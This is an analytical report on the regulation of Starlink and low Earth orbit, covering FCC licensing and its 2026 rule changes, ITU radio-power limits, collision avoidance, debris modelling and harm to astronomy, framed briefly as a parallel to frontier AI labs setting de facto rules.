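# Starlink, the governance of low Earth orbit, and how far the case resembles frontier AI labs

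## Who governs low Earth orbit and how Starlink grew

Starlink is an internet service that the American rocket company SpaceX runs from thousands of satellites in low Earth orbit, the region from about 160 to 2,000 km above the Earth. The comparison with frontier AI labs (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models) starts from a simple story in which a private firm builds faster than public bodies make rules, and the firm's practice becomes a de facto rule, which others must follow or adapt to though no law requires it. The safety policies that AI labs write for themselves may be another example of such a rule.

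People who describe Starlink's growth tend to say that the technology "outpaced" its regulators. That can mean that a regulator was too slow, that it had no power to act, or that it had the power and chose to approve. The remedy depends on which of these happened, because faster procedures do not help a regulator that lacks authority, and more authority will not restrain one that wants the satellites launched. The first step is therefore to establish who has the power to do what.

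### Three layers of authority

The oldest layer of governance is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Governments wrote it when they did nearly all spaceflight themselves, but Article VI also makes each state internationally responsible for what its private operators do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of them. SpaceX therefore has no direct obligations under the treaty, and the United States is responsible for its activities. Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for the corresponding interests of other states, and to consult them before an activity that might interfere harmfully with theirs. The treaty doesn't limit how many satellites one operator may fly or how close they may pass to someone else's, and no agency enforces it. A government that reviews an application for tens of thousands of satellites, approves it and supervises the operator has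 arguably done all that Article VI requires.

Two UN bodies try to fill in the detail. The Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which dates from 1958, decides only by consensus, so any member can block a text. In recent decades it has produced voluntary guidelines. The most relevant are the 2019 sustainability guidelines, which include recommendations that operators share contact details and orbital data and check for conjunctions, meaning predicted close approaches between two objects in orbit.

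The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) keeps the international rules on radio frequencies and satellite filings. These rules bind governments, but they matter to every operator because a communications satellite that cannot transmit is useless. The ITU does not license satellites, but an operator must file its planned orbits and frequencies with it through a government. The filing date largely determines which operators have to accommodate others. To discourage claims that exist only on paper, the ITU expects an operator to launch a tenth of a constellation's satellites within two years, half within five and all of them within seven, counted from the end of an initial seven-year period. The ITU cannot fine an operator that falls behind, but the operator loses part of its claim.

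National regulators issue the licences. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American commercial satellites' use of spectrum. Its power comes from the Communications Act of 1934, which covers wire and radio, and it reviews orbits and debris because a satellite needs a radio licence. The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) for Starlink shows how much the ITU depends on national licensing. SpaceX must fly its satellites in line with its ITU filings and submit new filings before it changes the constellation's layout. If a satellite that counted towards an ITU deadline strays more than 30 km from its declared altitude for over 60 days, SpaceX must tell the FCC, which then tells the ITU.

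An American licence does not entitle Starlink to serve customers in other countries, because each country decides whether a foreign operator may serve its territory. The FCC's order lists Starlink's service area as global but leaves other countries free to set their own radio limits for links to the ground inside their borders. A country can keep Starlink out only as far as it can enforce its refusal. Iran complained to the ITU that Starlink terminals were operating on its soil without permission, and in 2023 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board agreed that this broke the rules. The Board could do little more than press the United States and Norway, the governments responsible for the satellite filings, to have the terminals disabled. Even if a country keeps the terminals out, the satellites still pass overhead and can affect its spacecraft and night sky.

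### The growth of the constellation

Satellite internet used to come mainly from geostationary orbit, the ring 35,786 km up where a satellite stays over one point on the ground. According to *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026), a mathematical study of debris and launch rates, a signal to geostationary orbit and back travels about 71,600 km, which takes some 240 milliseconds before equipment adds any delay. In practice, users wait 500 to 700 milliseconds. Starlink cuts this to between 25 and 60 by flying its satellites much lower. But a low satellite covers only a small patch of the Earth and crosses the sky in minutes, so unbroken service requires a mega-constellation, a group of hundreds to many thousands of satellites that one operator runs as one system.

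In 2019, the year SpaceX launched its first batch of 60 Starlink satellites, low Earth orbit held about 3,000 satellites, many of them defunct. By October 2026 Starlink alone had more than 11,000, and SpaceX was adding a new batch every few days. Worldwide, operators launched 2,695 satellites in 2024 and 4,434 in 2025, a 65 percent rise that Gopalan and Honnappa attribute largely to broadband constellations. In 2025 Starlink made up about two-thirds of all working satellites. It had more than 10 million subscribers that year and took in $11.4 billion, making it the first satellite internet service to pass $10 billion in a year.

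Starlink's rivals have far fewer satellites in orbit, though the gap between their planned constellations is smaller. Amazon Leo has a little over 390 satellites in orbit and FCC permission for 7,736. Two Chinese operators, Guowang and Qianfan, plan a combined total of more than 28,000, while SpaceX has filed for up to 42,000. Starlink currently has roughly 28 times as many satellites in orbit as Amazon Leo, its main American competitor, and anyone who wants to operate at similar altitudes has to plan around it. The FCC has no authority over the Chinese operators unless they want American customers.

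### What the FCC approved, and when

The FCC first licensed Starlink in March 2018, for 4,425 satellites. That November it licensed 7,518 more in a higher radio band. SpaceX later dropped this second group as a separate constellation and made it part of Starlink's second generation.

SpaceX applied to launch its larger second generation of satellites in May 2020 and eventually asked for 29,988. In December 2022 the FCC approved 7,500 and deferred a decision on the rest. The first of these were working in their assigned orbit by February 10, 2023. Objectors petitioned the FCC to reconsider, but their petitions were still pending in January 2026, more than three years after the approval, and SpaceX had added several thousand satellites by then. The FCC's process can fairly be called too slow in this case, and the delay hurt the objectors rather than SpaceX.

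On January 9, 2026, the FCC authorized another 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, bringing the total for that generation to 15,000, and deferred a decision on the remaining 14,988. The chief of the FCC's Space Bureau made the decision under delegated authority, without a vote of the commissioners. Viasat, a rival satellite operator, had petitioned the FCC to deny the application. The bureau answered that it was proceeding "incrementally", and it considered how the satellites already in orbit had performed. It also let SpaceX lower satellites from around 530 km to around 480 km. For service within the United States, it waived the ITU's caps on the radio power that a constellation may add at receivers of geostationary systems. The FCC has since made this relaxation available to other operators by rule.

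The licence requires SpaceX to have half of the 15,000 satellites in place by December 1, 2028 and the rest by December 1, 2031. Every six months SpaceX must report its conjunctions, the manoeuvres that followed, and every satellite that failed and could no longer steer. The FCC also limits failures, which it measures in object-years, the total time that dead satellites stay in orbit. If the total passes 100 object-years, as it would if ten dead satellites each took eleven years to fall, SpaceX must stop launching until the FCC approves a new debris plan.

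This record does not seem to show a regulator overtaken by the company. The FCC had the application for two and a half years before it granted any of it, and it has twice given SpaceX far less than it asked for. Including the first generation, the licences now cover more than 19,000 satellites, against some 11,000 in orbit, so approval is ahead of deployment. The FCC was also open about wanting this, listing "American competitiveness and dominance in space" among the benefits of the January grant. One may think the FCC chose badly in approving the satellites, or that an agency whose statute concerns radio is the wrong body to weigh the interests of astronomers or other countries, but neither objection implies that it could not keep up.

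### A presumption of approval

In July 2026 the FCC extended this choice to all satellite licensing by replacing its entire rulebook, with the approval of all three commissioners. The FCC (2026) says the work took roughly 18 months and presents the result as a win for "American space superiority". Industry groups welcomed the change, and Breaking Defense's *FCC approves satellite spectrum license streamlining* (2026) quotes the Commercial Space Federation, a trade body, praising the lighter burden.

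Under the old rules, FCC staff read long technical narratives and judged each element of an application individually. Now the applicant fills in standard forms and certifies, point by point, that its system complies with the rules. The FCC has 30 days to publish the application or say what is missing. The public normally gets 15 days to comment, followed by 10 days for replies to any petition and 5 for responses to those replies. If the applicant has shown compliance, staff presume that a licence is in the public interest, an approach that the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) calls "default to yes". If the FCC has not decided within 60 days after the comment period, it must give the applicant specific reasons for the delay.

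The presumption does not apply in seven situations:

- the applicant cannot make one of the certifications;
- it asks for a waiver of a rule;
- it is a foreign-licensed operator seeking access to the American market;
- it has foreign owners of a kind that calls for review;
- it has joined a processing round, an annual window in which applicants for the same frequencies establish their standing towards one another;
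- the spectrum it wants is constrained;
- it needs to coordinate with federal users of the spectrum.

SpaceX's January 2026 application for Starlink would not have passed easily under the new rules. It needed waivers of the radio power limits, the national table of frequency allocations and the processing-round rules, and SpaceX had to coordinate with federal agencies in many frequency bands. Perry and Goel (2026), in *Ground Control to Major Reform*, a law firm's guide to the new rules, expect easy applications to get much easier but hard ones to stay hard. Which applications are hard depends on the rules, though. When the FCC turns one operator's waiver into a rule for everyone, as it did with the radio power limits, the next applicant can certify compliance where SpaceX had to request a waiver. This is one way a company's practice becomes law by public vote.

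Most of the other changes also relax the rules. Licences normally run for 20 years. Constellations outside the processing rounds no longer have to post a bond. Those in a round post $10 million, an amount that shrinks as they launch satellites and reaches zero at 90 percent deployment. The FCC can grant a licence before it has seen the final debris plan, but the operator may not integrate, launch or operate its satellites until the plan is approved.

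One change goes the other way and requires every licensee, and every foreign operator with access to the American market, to share its ephemeris data, the predicted positions of its satellites over time. Perry and Goel note that the new rules also apply to existing licensees, from an effective date that the Space Bureau announces separately. Because access to American customers is valuable, a national regulator can regulate many foreign constellations this way without a treaty, though not those whose operators never seek that access.

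### The UN committee in June 2026

Five weeks before the FCC's vote, COPUOS failed to agree even on recommendations about the same subject. An expert group had drafted advice on how to put two of the 2019 guidelines into practice, on sharing contact and orbital information and on checking for conjunctions. It could not reach consensus and agreed to hold up to four more meetings before February 2027. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026), published by the Secure World Foundation, an observer at the committee, lists other items that also failed to win consensus, including the work plan of the group on long-term sustainability and a proposal for a UN space summit in 2027.

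The committee now has 110 member states, six of them new in 2026, and 84 states attended the session. Late and missing payments to the UN had shortened it from eight days to seven. Speakers in the general debate had four minutes each. The secretariat finished some translated documents only on the last afternoon, hours before delegates had to adopt the report.

They did not adopt it. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026) shows delegates going through the draft paragraph by paragraph, arguing over whether each one recorded a procedure, a view or a decision. The interpreters' time ran out at about a quarter past seven that evening, and the meeting carried on without them. The American delegate would not agree to the schedule of work for 2027, and later refused the wording under which the Italian chair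 would have written a summary on his own responsibility. Egypt and South Africa regretted that the text no longer mentioned developing countries, a term the United States had rejected in February. Canada's delegate asked for a consolidated text because it was unclear which paragraphs everyone had accepted.

More money would have given the delegates another day and perhaps a tidier draft, but members would still have had a veto. Martinez reports that they remain firmly attached to consensus, even as each new member makes it harder to reach. An agreed report would not have bound SpaceX or the FCC either. The shortage of funds does more direct harm at the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, the committee's secretariat, which is struggling to keep the registration records of space objects up to date, as the existing space treaties require. The committee ended its session without an agreed agenda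 for 2027, and Italy promised to hold consultations aimed at settling the matter at the General Assembly in October 2026.

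## How the United States replaced the international limits on satellite radio power

A dish that receives television or internet from geostationary orbit stays pointed at one spot in the sky. Low satellites that use the same frequencies keep crossing its line of sight, where the dish is most sensitive. A Starlink satellite overhead at 480 km is also about 75 times closer than a geostationary one. Because signal strength falls with the square of the distance, a transmission of equal power would arrive about 5,600 times stronger. Low satellites transmit with far less power than geostationary ones, but the dish still cannot separate the two signals.

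The ITU's rules give geostationary systems priority, regardless of filing dates. A constellation must not cause them "unacceptable interference" and cannot demand protection from them. The equivalent power flux density (EPFD) limits, which the FCC waived for Starlink, quantify that duty as caps on radio power.

### How a cap on power limits the number of satellites

To find the EPFD at a dish, engineers add up the contributions of all the constellation's satellites in view:

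$$\text{EPFD} = 10\log_{10}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i \cdot \frac{G_t(\theta_i)}{4\pi d_i^2} \cdot \frac{G_r(\varphi_i)}{G_{r,\max}}\right)$$

Here $P_i$ is the power in watts that satellite $i$ transmits within a small reference slice of spectrum. $G_t(\theta_i)$ is the gain of the satellite's antenna towards the dish, or how strongly it concentrates power in that direction. Dividing by $4\pi d_i^2$ accounts for the power spreading over a sphere whose radius is the distance $d_i$. The last fraction is the dish's sensitivity towards the low satellite divided by its sensitivity straight ahead, so a satellite far off to the side contributes little. The result is in decibels relative to one watt per square metre.

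If one satellite alone brings the total exactly to the cap, a second that contributes equally doubles the total, which adds 3 decibels. Eight such satellites exceed the cap by 9 decibels. To return to the cap, each would have to cut its power to an eighth, which would slow its own customers' connections.

In practice, satellites that appear close to the geostationary arc, the line of geostationary satellites across the sky, contribute most of the sum. Operators therefore set an avoidance angle, and a satellite stops serving a place while it appears from there to be within that angle of the arc. In a common ITU model of dish antennas, sensitivity off to the side, measured in decibels, falls by 25 times the logarithm of the angle. Reducing the avoidance angle from 10 degrees to 4 can therefore raise the closest satellite's contribution about tenfold.

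Starlink at first met the limits by keeping 10 degrees away and letting only one satellite at a time serve a given area on a given frequency. Launching more satellites would not raise that number.

### From petition to rule

Engineers worked out the limits in the late 1990s, when the constellations they were meant for were mostly still plans. The ITU adopted them in 2000, and the FCC copied them into its own rules. In 2019 the ITU's members chose a different method, based on lost service instead of incoming power, for higher frequencies between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz. Ten countries in the Americas, including the United States, then proposed that WRC-27, the ITU's radio conference in Shanghai in late 2027, review the older limits. The 2023 conference refused to put the review on the agenda and asked only for technical studies, "without any regulatory consequences".

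The studies have gone slowly. The FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), the order that replaced the limits, cites the chair's report of a working party meeting in May 2025. Members spent three of their four sessions introducing nine contributions and could not agree even on a title for the joint document. The FCC blames delaying tactics. Whether or not the FCC is right, the delay came from disagreement among governments, which a faster procedure would not have removed.

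SpaceX had meanwhile petitioned the FCC to change the American rules. On April 28, 2025, the FCC granted the petition by opening a public proceeding. Starlink's January 2026 waiver, issued while that proceeding was still open, let eight satellites serve one area on the same frequency with an avoidance angle of 4 degrees. Amazon received a similar waiver in February (the order's main text gives the date as February 20, but its footnote gives February 10). On April 30, 2026, the commissioners adopted the new rules, as order FCC 26-26, for every constellation serving the United States.

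None of this broke the ITU's rules, which allow a constellation to exceed the limits on the territory of any country whose government agrees. The United States agreed for its own territory. The limits still apply everywhere else, and the FCC expects American-licensed satellites to use narrow beams to stay within them in Canada and Mexico. The ITU could not have stopped the change by working faster, because its own members had written the exemption.

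### What the FCC put in their place

The new rules cover transmissions from satellites to the ground at 10.7–12.7, 17.3–18.6 and 19.7–20.2 GHz. Low-orbit and geostationary operators must first try in good faith to reach a private agreement. Where they have none, the constellation's operator must show by calculation that it meets four conditions:

- links that can slow down when reception worsens, a technique called adaptive coding and modulation, lose no more than 3 percent of their throughput, as a time-weighted average;
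- no link is unavailable for more than an extra 0.1 percent of the time;
- on links that cannot slow down, such as television broadcasts, interference stays at least 10.5 decibels below the receiver's own noise (about 9 percent of it) for 80 percent of the time;
- satellites keep at least 3 degrees away from the geostationary arc.

An operator may begin service once it has filed its calculation, before the FCC has ruled on it, as long as it causes no harmful interference. The FCC sees no need for public comment on these calculations, but operators must share them with geostationary companies that need them to assess interference. Operators can instead keep to the old limits. The provisions that allow the new method take effect only after the White House budget office reviews their paperwork requirements.

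The FCC predicts that a constellation's capacity in a given area could rise by 100 to 700 percent. Those figures come from SpaceX's and Amazon's own filings and are based on counting satellites, so going from one satellite to two adds 100 percent and going from one to eight adds 700 percent.

The FCC's claim of benefits "well over $2 billion" is weak. It comes from the agency's own staff, whose estimates range from $1.4 billion to $19.9 billion over five years. The staff counted extra profits for satellite operators, using the 58 percent margin that analysts had estimated for Starlink, and left out gains to consumers. The only cost they counted was about $160,000 of engineers' and lawyers' time, because the FCC had already concluded that geostationary operators would suffer no significant harm. The estimates also rely on a market forecast for "satellite data services" whose title lists image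 data and data analytics as the types of service, so it may not cover broadband at all.

The staff also looked at a study by the economist Harold Furchtgott-Roth, who estimated that the world would gain $10 billion to $100 billion if all countries relaxed the limits. They found that he had not justified his assumed price cuts of 10 to 50 percent, but they still took his lowest figure, assigned a quarter of it to the United States, and arrived at $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion.

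### Whether the old limits protected too much

There is a good case that the old limits were too strict. An American study submitted to the ITU found that two geostationary satellites would have to be at least 25 degrees apart in the lower of the two frequency ranges, and 46 degrees in the higher, to give each other the same protection as the old limits gave them. The ITU treats interference between geostationary satellites as negligible beyond 6 and 8 degrees respectively, and the FCC spaces them 2 degrees apart. Amazon calculated that a constellation obeying the old limits would reduce a geostationary link's throughput by at most 0.162 percent. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, supported a new framework and later joined SpaceX in proposing that even the new protections should eventually expire. The FCC declined that proposal for now. SES,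 a Luxembourg company that opposed the order, conceded that the limits at 19.7–20.2 GHz are stricter than necessary.

It is harder to show that the new limits protect geostationary services enough. The FCC relies mainly on tests that SpaceX ran in Romania, Colombia, Nigeria, Jordan and Botswana. In one test, engineers connected a spectrum analyser to an ordinary geostationary terminal while eight Starlink satellites at a time served the area, staying 4 degrees away from the geostationary arc. The terminal lost less than about 0.7 percent of its throughput. In Colombia, the link was unavailable for an additional 0.05 percent or so of the time, half the increase that the new rule allows.

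These are the only measurements anyone submitted, and they come from one company's tests of its own system. The tests covered only the lowest of the three bands, did not last through a full year of rain, and used terminals at the centre of the geostationary beam, where the wanted signal is strongest. DirecTV, the American satellite broadcaster, asked for independent tests. The FCC answered that these would take time and strain its resources without necessarily changing the result. It added that SES and the French operator Eutelsat run their own constellations and could have measured the effect themselves.

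The objectors relied on simulations instead. DirecTV found that a dish in Lima would exceed the 0.1 percent limit if Starlink used the configuration SpaceX had tested. It also simulated Amazon's system with sixteen satellites and a 2-degree angle, and found 1.47 percent for a dish in Utah. Eutelsat argued that a network with an average loss of 3 percent can still lose nearly 14 percent for about 15 minutes a day. The FCC considers this a worst case that would occur only if both networks needed their full capacity at once and the customer had a small, sensitive dish.

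Even 0.1 percent comes to almost nine hours a year, while a link that works 99.99 percent of the time is normally down for less than one hour. Companies that sell such links to banks or armed forces therefore have reason to worry. The FCC replied that these customers use larger dishes, which pick up much less interference from the side, and that the most vulnerable dish determines how a constellation may operate. It also noted that no operator had submitted a service contract to show the harm.

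On the simulations, the FCC points out that it will not allow a configuration that fails the calculation. That is a fair answer if the calculation covers the right dishes. The calculation uses 328 reference links, which SpaceX compiled from ITU and FCC records. SpaceX left out dishes under 45 cm and those on aircraft and ships, over the objections of SES and others. The FCC adopted the list because critics had offered no full alternative, and told the Space Bureau to begin reviewing it within 15 days. So SpaceX had asked for the rule, supplied the measurements and compiled the list the FCC uses to check compliance. The FCC had the authority and the time to do otherwise, but it chose to proceed on evidence from the best-equipped company.

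The order also sets no limit on the interference that several constellations may cause together. The FCC says that nobody proposed a workable figure, and that the ITU, which does have aggregate limits, has not settled how operators should share them after more than 25 years. The FCC expects the combined interference to be less than the sum of what each constellation causes alone. SpaceX tested only Starlink, so its measurements cannot confirm this.

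### Persuading other countries

The FCC wants the ITU to adopt something similar. By November 23, 2026, the United States had settled its positions on 20 agenda items for WRC-27, according to SatNews' *United States Finalizes 20 Agenda Item Positions Ahead of WRC-27 Spectrum Negotiations* (2026). WRC-27 will not decide on the EPFD limits, because the 2023 conference asked only for studies. The conferences meet roughly every four years, so any binding change would likely come in 2031.

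Governments are divided. Colombia, Jordan and Nigeria put their names to SpaceX's test reports at the ITU. SES and other operators warned the FCC that separate national rules would create a patchwork. The FCC accepted that this might happen but judged that the benefits to Americans outweighed it.

The United States can also put pressure on other countries through access to its market. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that also supported the EPFD change, explains that since 1997 the FCC has let satellites licensed by members of the World Trade Organization serve Americans with few obstacles, presuming that those countries' markets were open in return. In March 2026 the agency began to question that presumption. Advanced Television's *FCC seeks fair play over foreign satellite access* (2026) reports that it named the draft EU space law and the EU's proposed Digital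 Networks Act as new barriers. *FCC Seeks Comment on Satellite Market Access Reciprocity*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, adds higher fees for foreign operators, limits on foreign ownership, and public contracts that favour local companies.

The FCC is due to vote in December 2026 on a proposal to place the same kinds of restrictions on foreign satellite operators that their home countries place on American ones (Neenan, 2026, *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing*). Faleti (2026), in *FCC Considers Reciprocal Restrictions on Foreign Satellite Operators Amid US-Europe Tensions*, links the proposal to disputes with Europe over spectrum and licensing. The vote had not yet taken place on November 28, when SatNews published *FCC Moves to Mirror Foreign Satellite Rules Ahead of December Vote* (2026). Approval would only open the proposal for comment, and no operator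 would face a new restriction until the commissioners voted again.

The proposal is in tension with the EPFD order, in which the FCC stressed that every country is sovereign over spectrum on its own territory. If a country used this sovereignty to restrict Starlink, its own operators might now be restricted in the United States. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, argues that foreign governments acted first by regulating American satellite companies differently from their own.

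### Filing early and arriving late

The ITU filing date matters between constellations, though not between constellations and geostationary systems. Governments therefore have a reason to file early for very large numbers of satellites, and some do. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 in 2021. In the last week of December 2025, China filed for about 200,000, nearly all of them in two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, of 96,714 satellites each.

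The ITU's launch deadlines make such claims much less valuable. CTC-1 and CTC-2 would need about 19,300 satellites in orbit by the end of 2034, half of the total by the end of 2037 and all of it by the end of 2039. An operator that only just met the 2034 deadline would then have to launch almost 26,000 satellites a year to meet the next one, nearly six times the number launched worldwide in 2025. If the operator misses the first deadline, the ITU cuts the claim to ten times the number of satellites in orbit. With 2,000 satellites in orbit at the end of 2034, for example, China's claim would shrink to 20,000. An operator that misses the second deadline keeps twice the number it has in orbit, and one that misses the last keeps only the satellites it has launched.

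Filing early thus secures little unless the company also builds. Building early helps more, but it hasn't yet shut anyone out of radio spectrum. Amazon received its waiver within weeks of SpaceX's, and the order gives every constellation the same allowance. Relaxed limits also help newcomers because each satellite can do more. Furchtgott-Roth estimated that a constellation needing 462 satellites under the old rules could cover the same area with 360. Newcomers also benefit because the United States has no aggregate cap, so a first mover cannot use up a shared allowance before they arrive. Without that cap, geostationary operators bear the risk of combined interference from all the constellations.

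Under FCC rules from 2024, a constellation licensed in a later processing round must protect those from earlier rounds, reducing their throughput by no more than 3 percent and their availability by no more than 0.4 percent. This burdens newer constellations, but less than the protection they owe geostationary systems. Amazon's main difficulty, however, has been launching its satellites. In January 2026 it asked the FCC for more time to launch half of its first 3,236 satellites, citing a shortage of rockets, and it has bought some of its launches from SpaceX.

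## Collision risk and astronomy

The ITU has priority rules for radio, but no treaty establishes which of two satellites must give way, beyond the Outer Space Treaty's general duty of "due regard". When a close approach looks dangerous, the operators decide between themselves what to do, often by email.

### Who gives way

On September 2, 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) fired the thrusters of its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus to avoid Starlink 44, which SpaceX had lowered to about 320 km. ESA had contacted SpaceX days earlier, when the estimated chance of a collision was about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX had replied that it did not plan to move. The estimate then rose above 1 in 1,000, ten times the level at which ESA acts. SpaceX said afterwards that a fault in its paging system had kept its engineer from seeing the later messages. Neither side had broken a rule, and Aeolus had no right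 of way for having been in its orbit first.

In December 2025, a Chinese rocket released nine satellites, one of which passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite at an altitude of 560 km. Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink engineering, complained that nobody had coordinated the launch with SpaceX. CAS Space, which launched the rocket, answered that it had chosen its launch window to avoid known objects, and that the close pass came nearly 48 hours after the satellites had separated, when its own job was over. If so, the satellite's owner was responsible for telling others where it was going, which the UN's voluntary 2019 guidelines recommend.

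### SpaceX's own traffic rules

SpaceX now handles most collision avoidance itself. Starlink satellites plan their manoeuvres without human input and, as Gopalan and Honnappa note, are the ones that move by default. A fixed default is useful because two satellites that both move to avoid a collision can end up hitting each other. In a 2021 agreement with NASA, SpaceX agreed to move Starlink satellites out of the way of NASA's spacecraft, and NASA agreed that its own would generally hold course.

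In its half-yearly reports to the FCC, SpaceX said its satellites made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2024 to May 2025 and about 149,000 from June to November. That is nearly 300,000 in a year, or about one every two minutes. The total reflects traffic, but also SpaceX's caution in moving a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds about 3 in 10 million, while many operators wait until it reaches 1 in 10,000.

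SpaceX built a tracking system called Stargaze to find out where other objects are. It uses the satellites' star trackers, small cameras that determine which way a satellite is pointing and also detect objects crossing their view. SpaceX shares the resulting data on close approaches with other operators for free. According to SpaceX, another company's satellite was due to miss a Starlink satellite by about 9 km, but it changed course five hours beforehand, cutting the expected distance to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change, and the Starlink satellite moved within an hour.

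SpaceX also decided to lower about 4,400 satellites from about 550 km to about 480 km during 2026. Less debris orbits at that height, and a dead satellite falls to Earth in months instead of years. But Gopalan and Honnappa point out that the thicker air also shortens the life of working satellites.

These practices are the closest thing low Earth orbit has to traffic rules, and other operators benefit from them. But SpaceX can change most of them at will, unless they are fixed by a licence or an agreement such as NASA's. The default also works less well when the other satellite belongs to an automated constellation with its own default, or to an operator that doesn't share its plans and isn't covered by the FCC's new data-sharing rule.

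Satellites in low Earth orbit have quickly become more dependent on manoeuvres to avoid collisions. Gopalan and Honnappa cite the CRASH Clock, an estimate by Thiele and colleagues of how soon a collision would occur if all avoidance manoeuvres stopped. The estimate fell from 164 days in 2018 to 5.5 days in 2025.

### When avoidance gets overloaded

Most models of orbital debris treat avoidance as having a fixed success rate. Gopalan and Honnappa instead assume that it gets worse as debris accumulates, because satellites have limited computing power and trackers struggle to follow thousands of new fragments at once. In their model, a satellite fails to avoid a fragment on a collision course with probability

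$$\alpha(q) = \alpha_0 + (1-\alpha_0)\,\frac{q}{q+Q}$$

Here $q$ is the number of fragments, $Q$ is the avoidance capacity, and $\alpha_0$ is the chance that avoidance fails when there is no overload. If $\alpha_0$ is 0.05 and $Q$ is 10, avoidance fails 5 percent of the time with almost no fragments and 52.5 percent of the time with ten (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525).

Each failure destroys a satellite and creates more fragments, which cause more failures. Over a certain range of launch rates, an orbit can therefore settle into either of two stable states, one with little debris and one with a lot. If the launch rate rises past a tipping point, the low-debris state disappears, and the orbit recovers only if the rate falls to a second, lower threshold.

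| Chance of failure without overload | Tipping point (launch rate, model units) | Recovery threshold, approximate | Cut needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.04 | 1.73 | 15% |
| 5% | 2.51 | 1.86 | 26% |
| 0.5% | 3.19 | 1.95 | 39% |

Going from the least to the most reliable collision avoidance raises the tipping point by 56 percent but the recovery threshold by only about 13 percent. Better avoidance lets operators launch more satellites, but it also makes recovery harder if they pass the tipping point.

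The fragment count also gives late warning, because it stays low for a while after the launch rate passes the tipping point and only then jumps. The delay is longer when the launch rate grows slowly. In the example with 5 percent failures, 99 percent of satellites complete their missions at the tipping point, but only 17 percent do at a launch rate of 4.

Gopalan and Honnappa propose restricting launches as fragments accumulate. A limit based on the number of working satellites would backfire, because when debris destroyed satellites, the limit would let operators launch replacements into the same debris.

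The model is simplified, and its launch rates do not convert into satellites per year. It treats one band of altitude as isolated and assumes that working satellites always avoid each other and dead satellites. In the example, each collision produces eight fragments, but the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 produced more than 2,300 large enough to catalogue. The model therefore cannot show how close Starlink's orbits are to a tipping point, but it does give a reason not to treat a low debris count as proof that the launch rate is safe.

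No regulator today has the power to apply the remedy to a whole orbit. The FCC's cap on failed Starlink satellites does not cover anyone else's debris, and the FCC cannot restrict Chinese launches.

### Streaks, glow and radio leakage

A sunlit satellite leaves a bright streak across any long exposure it passes through. This affects telescopes on the ground and also those in low Earth orbit, because many satellites fly above them. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Borlaff, Marcum and Howell simulated about 18 months of observations by four space telescopes, with between 100 and one million satellites in orbit. *Satellite constellations could obscure most space telescope observations by late 2030s* reports that the simulation used the registered plans of every constellation.

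*Planned satellite constellations may swamp future orbiting telescopes* estimates that if all of the roughly 560,000 satellites then planned were launched, over a third of the Hubble telescope's images and almost all of those from the other telescopes studied would contain at least one satellite streak. An average image would contain two streaks if taken by Hubble and 92 if taken by China's Xuntian telescope. Many of the planned satellites may never be launched.

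Hainaut (2026), of the European Southern Observatory (ESO), also calculated in *Large or bright satellite constellations* how much satellites brighten the sky as a whole for telescopes on the ground. He adapted a model of how the atmosphere scatters moonlight and checked it against observations. ESO's *Beyond the limit* (2026) gives his results for the million satellites that SpaceX wants to use as data centres. Two hours into the night, a standard camera on ESO's Very Large Telescope in Chile would lose up to 28 percent of its field of view.

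That figure assumes satellites too faint to see with the naked eye. If they were slightly brighter, a camera like the one at the Rubin Observatory could lose most of its images for several hours a night. A bright streak saturates the detector and produces ghost streaks. Hainaut recommends at most 100,000 faint satellites in total, the level at which losses would be similar to those from equipment failure. He says this is not a hard number and that he would prefer 50,000. About 14,000 satellites were in orbit when ESO published the study.

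Starlink's effect on radio astronomy is already measurable. Grigg, Tingay and Sokolowski (2025) examined about 76 million images of the whole sky, taken over some 29 days with a prototype station for the SKA-Low radio telescope in Western Australia. They detected 1,806 different Starlink satellites. In the worst datasets, about 30 percent of images contained one. Of these satellites, 703 emitted between 150.05 and 153 MHz, a range in which the ITU gives radio astronomy some protection. The ITU's rules are about deliberate transmissions, but much of this radiation is unintended leakage from onboard electronics, so SpaceX can interfere with a telescope without breaking the rules.

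### Voluntary measures and the National Science Foundation

SpaceX began dimming its satellites in 2020, before a regulator required it. A test satellite with a dark coating was about half as bright as the others, and later sunshades cut brightness to about a third. SpaceX dropped the sunshades when it added laser links, because the shades would have blocked them, and now uses a film that reflects sunlight away from the ground. Lowering the satellites partly offsets this dimming. A satellite overhead at 480 km looks about 30 percent brighter than the same one at 550 km, though it spends more of the night in the Earth's shadow.

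In January 2023 SpaceX and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds many of the main American observatories, announced a coordination agreement. SpaceX agreed to work towards making its satellites too faint to see with the naked eye and to protect certain radio observations. Starlink satellites also steer their beams away from some radio telescopes. The FCC has required such agreements of operators including SpaceX, according to the American Institute of Physics, so this one was not purely voluntary. But the FCC left the terms to SpaceX and the NSF and did not itself set a brightness limit.

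The FCC departed from that practice in July 2026, when it let Reflect Orbital, a start-up that plans to sell sunlight at night using mirrors in orbit, fly a demonstration satellite without requiring an NSF agreement. Dara Norman, president of the American Astronomical Society, had asked Congress in February to write safeguards for coordination into law. Norman (2026) warned that a bill to speed up satellite licensing would leave the FCC no opportunity to arrange that coordination.

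### A licence for a million satellites

SpaceX, which also owns an AI lab, applied on January 30, 2026 to launch up to one million satellites that would work as data centres. The FCC (2026) gave the public until March 6 to comment or object, and nearly 1,500 comments arrived. Replying to objectors, SpaceX (2026) argued that sunlight and natural cooling would let it provide computing power at a scale impossible on the ground, with much less environmental damage.

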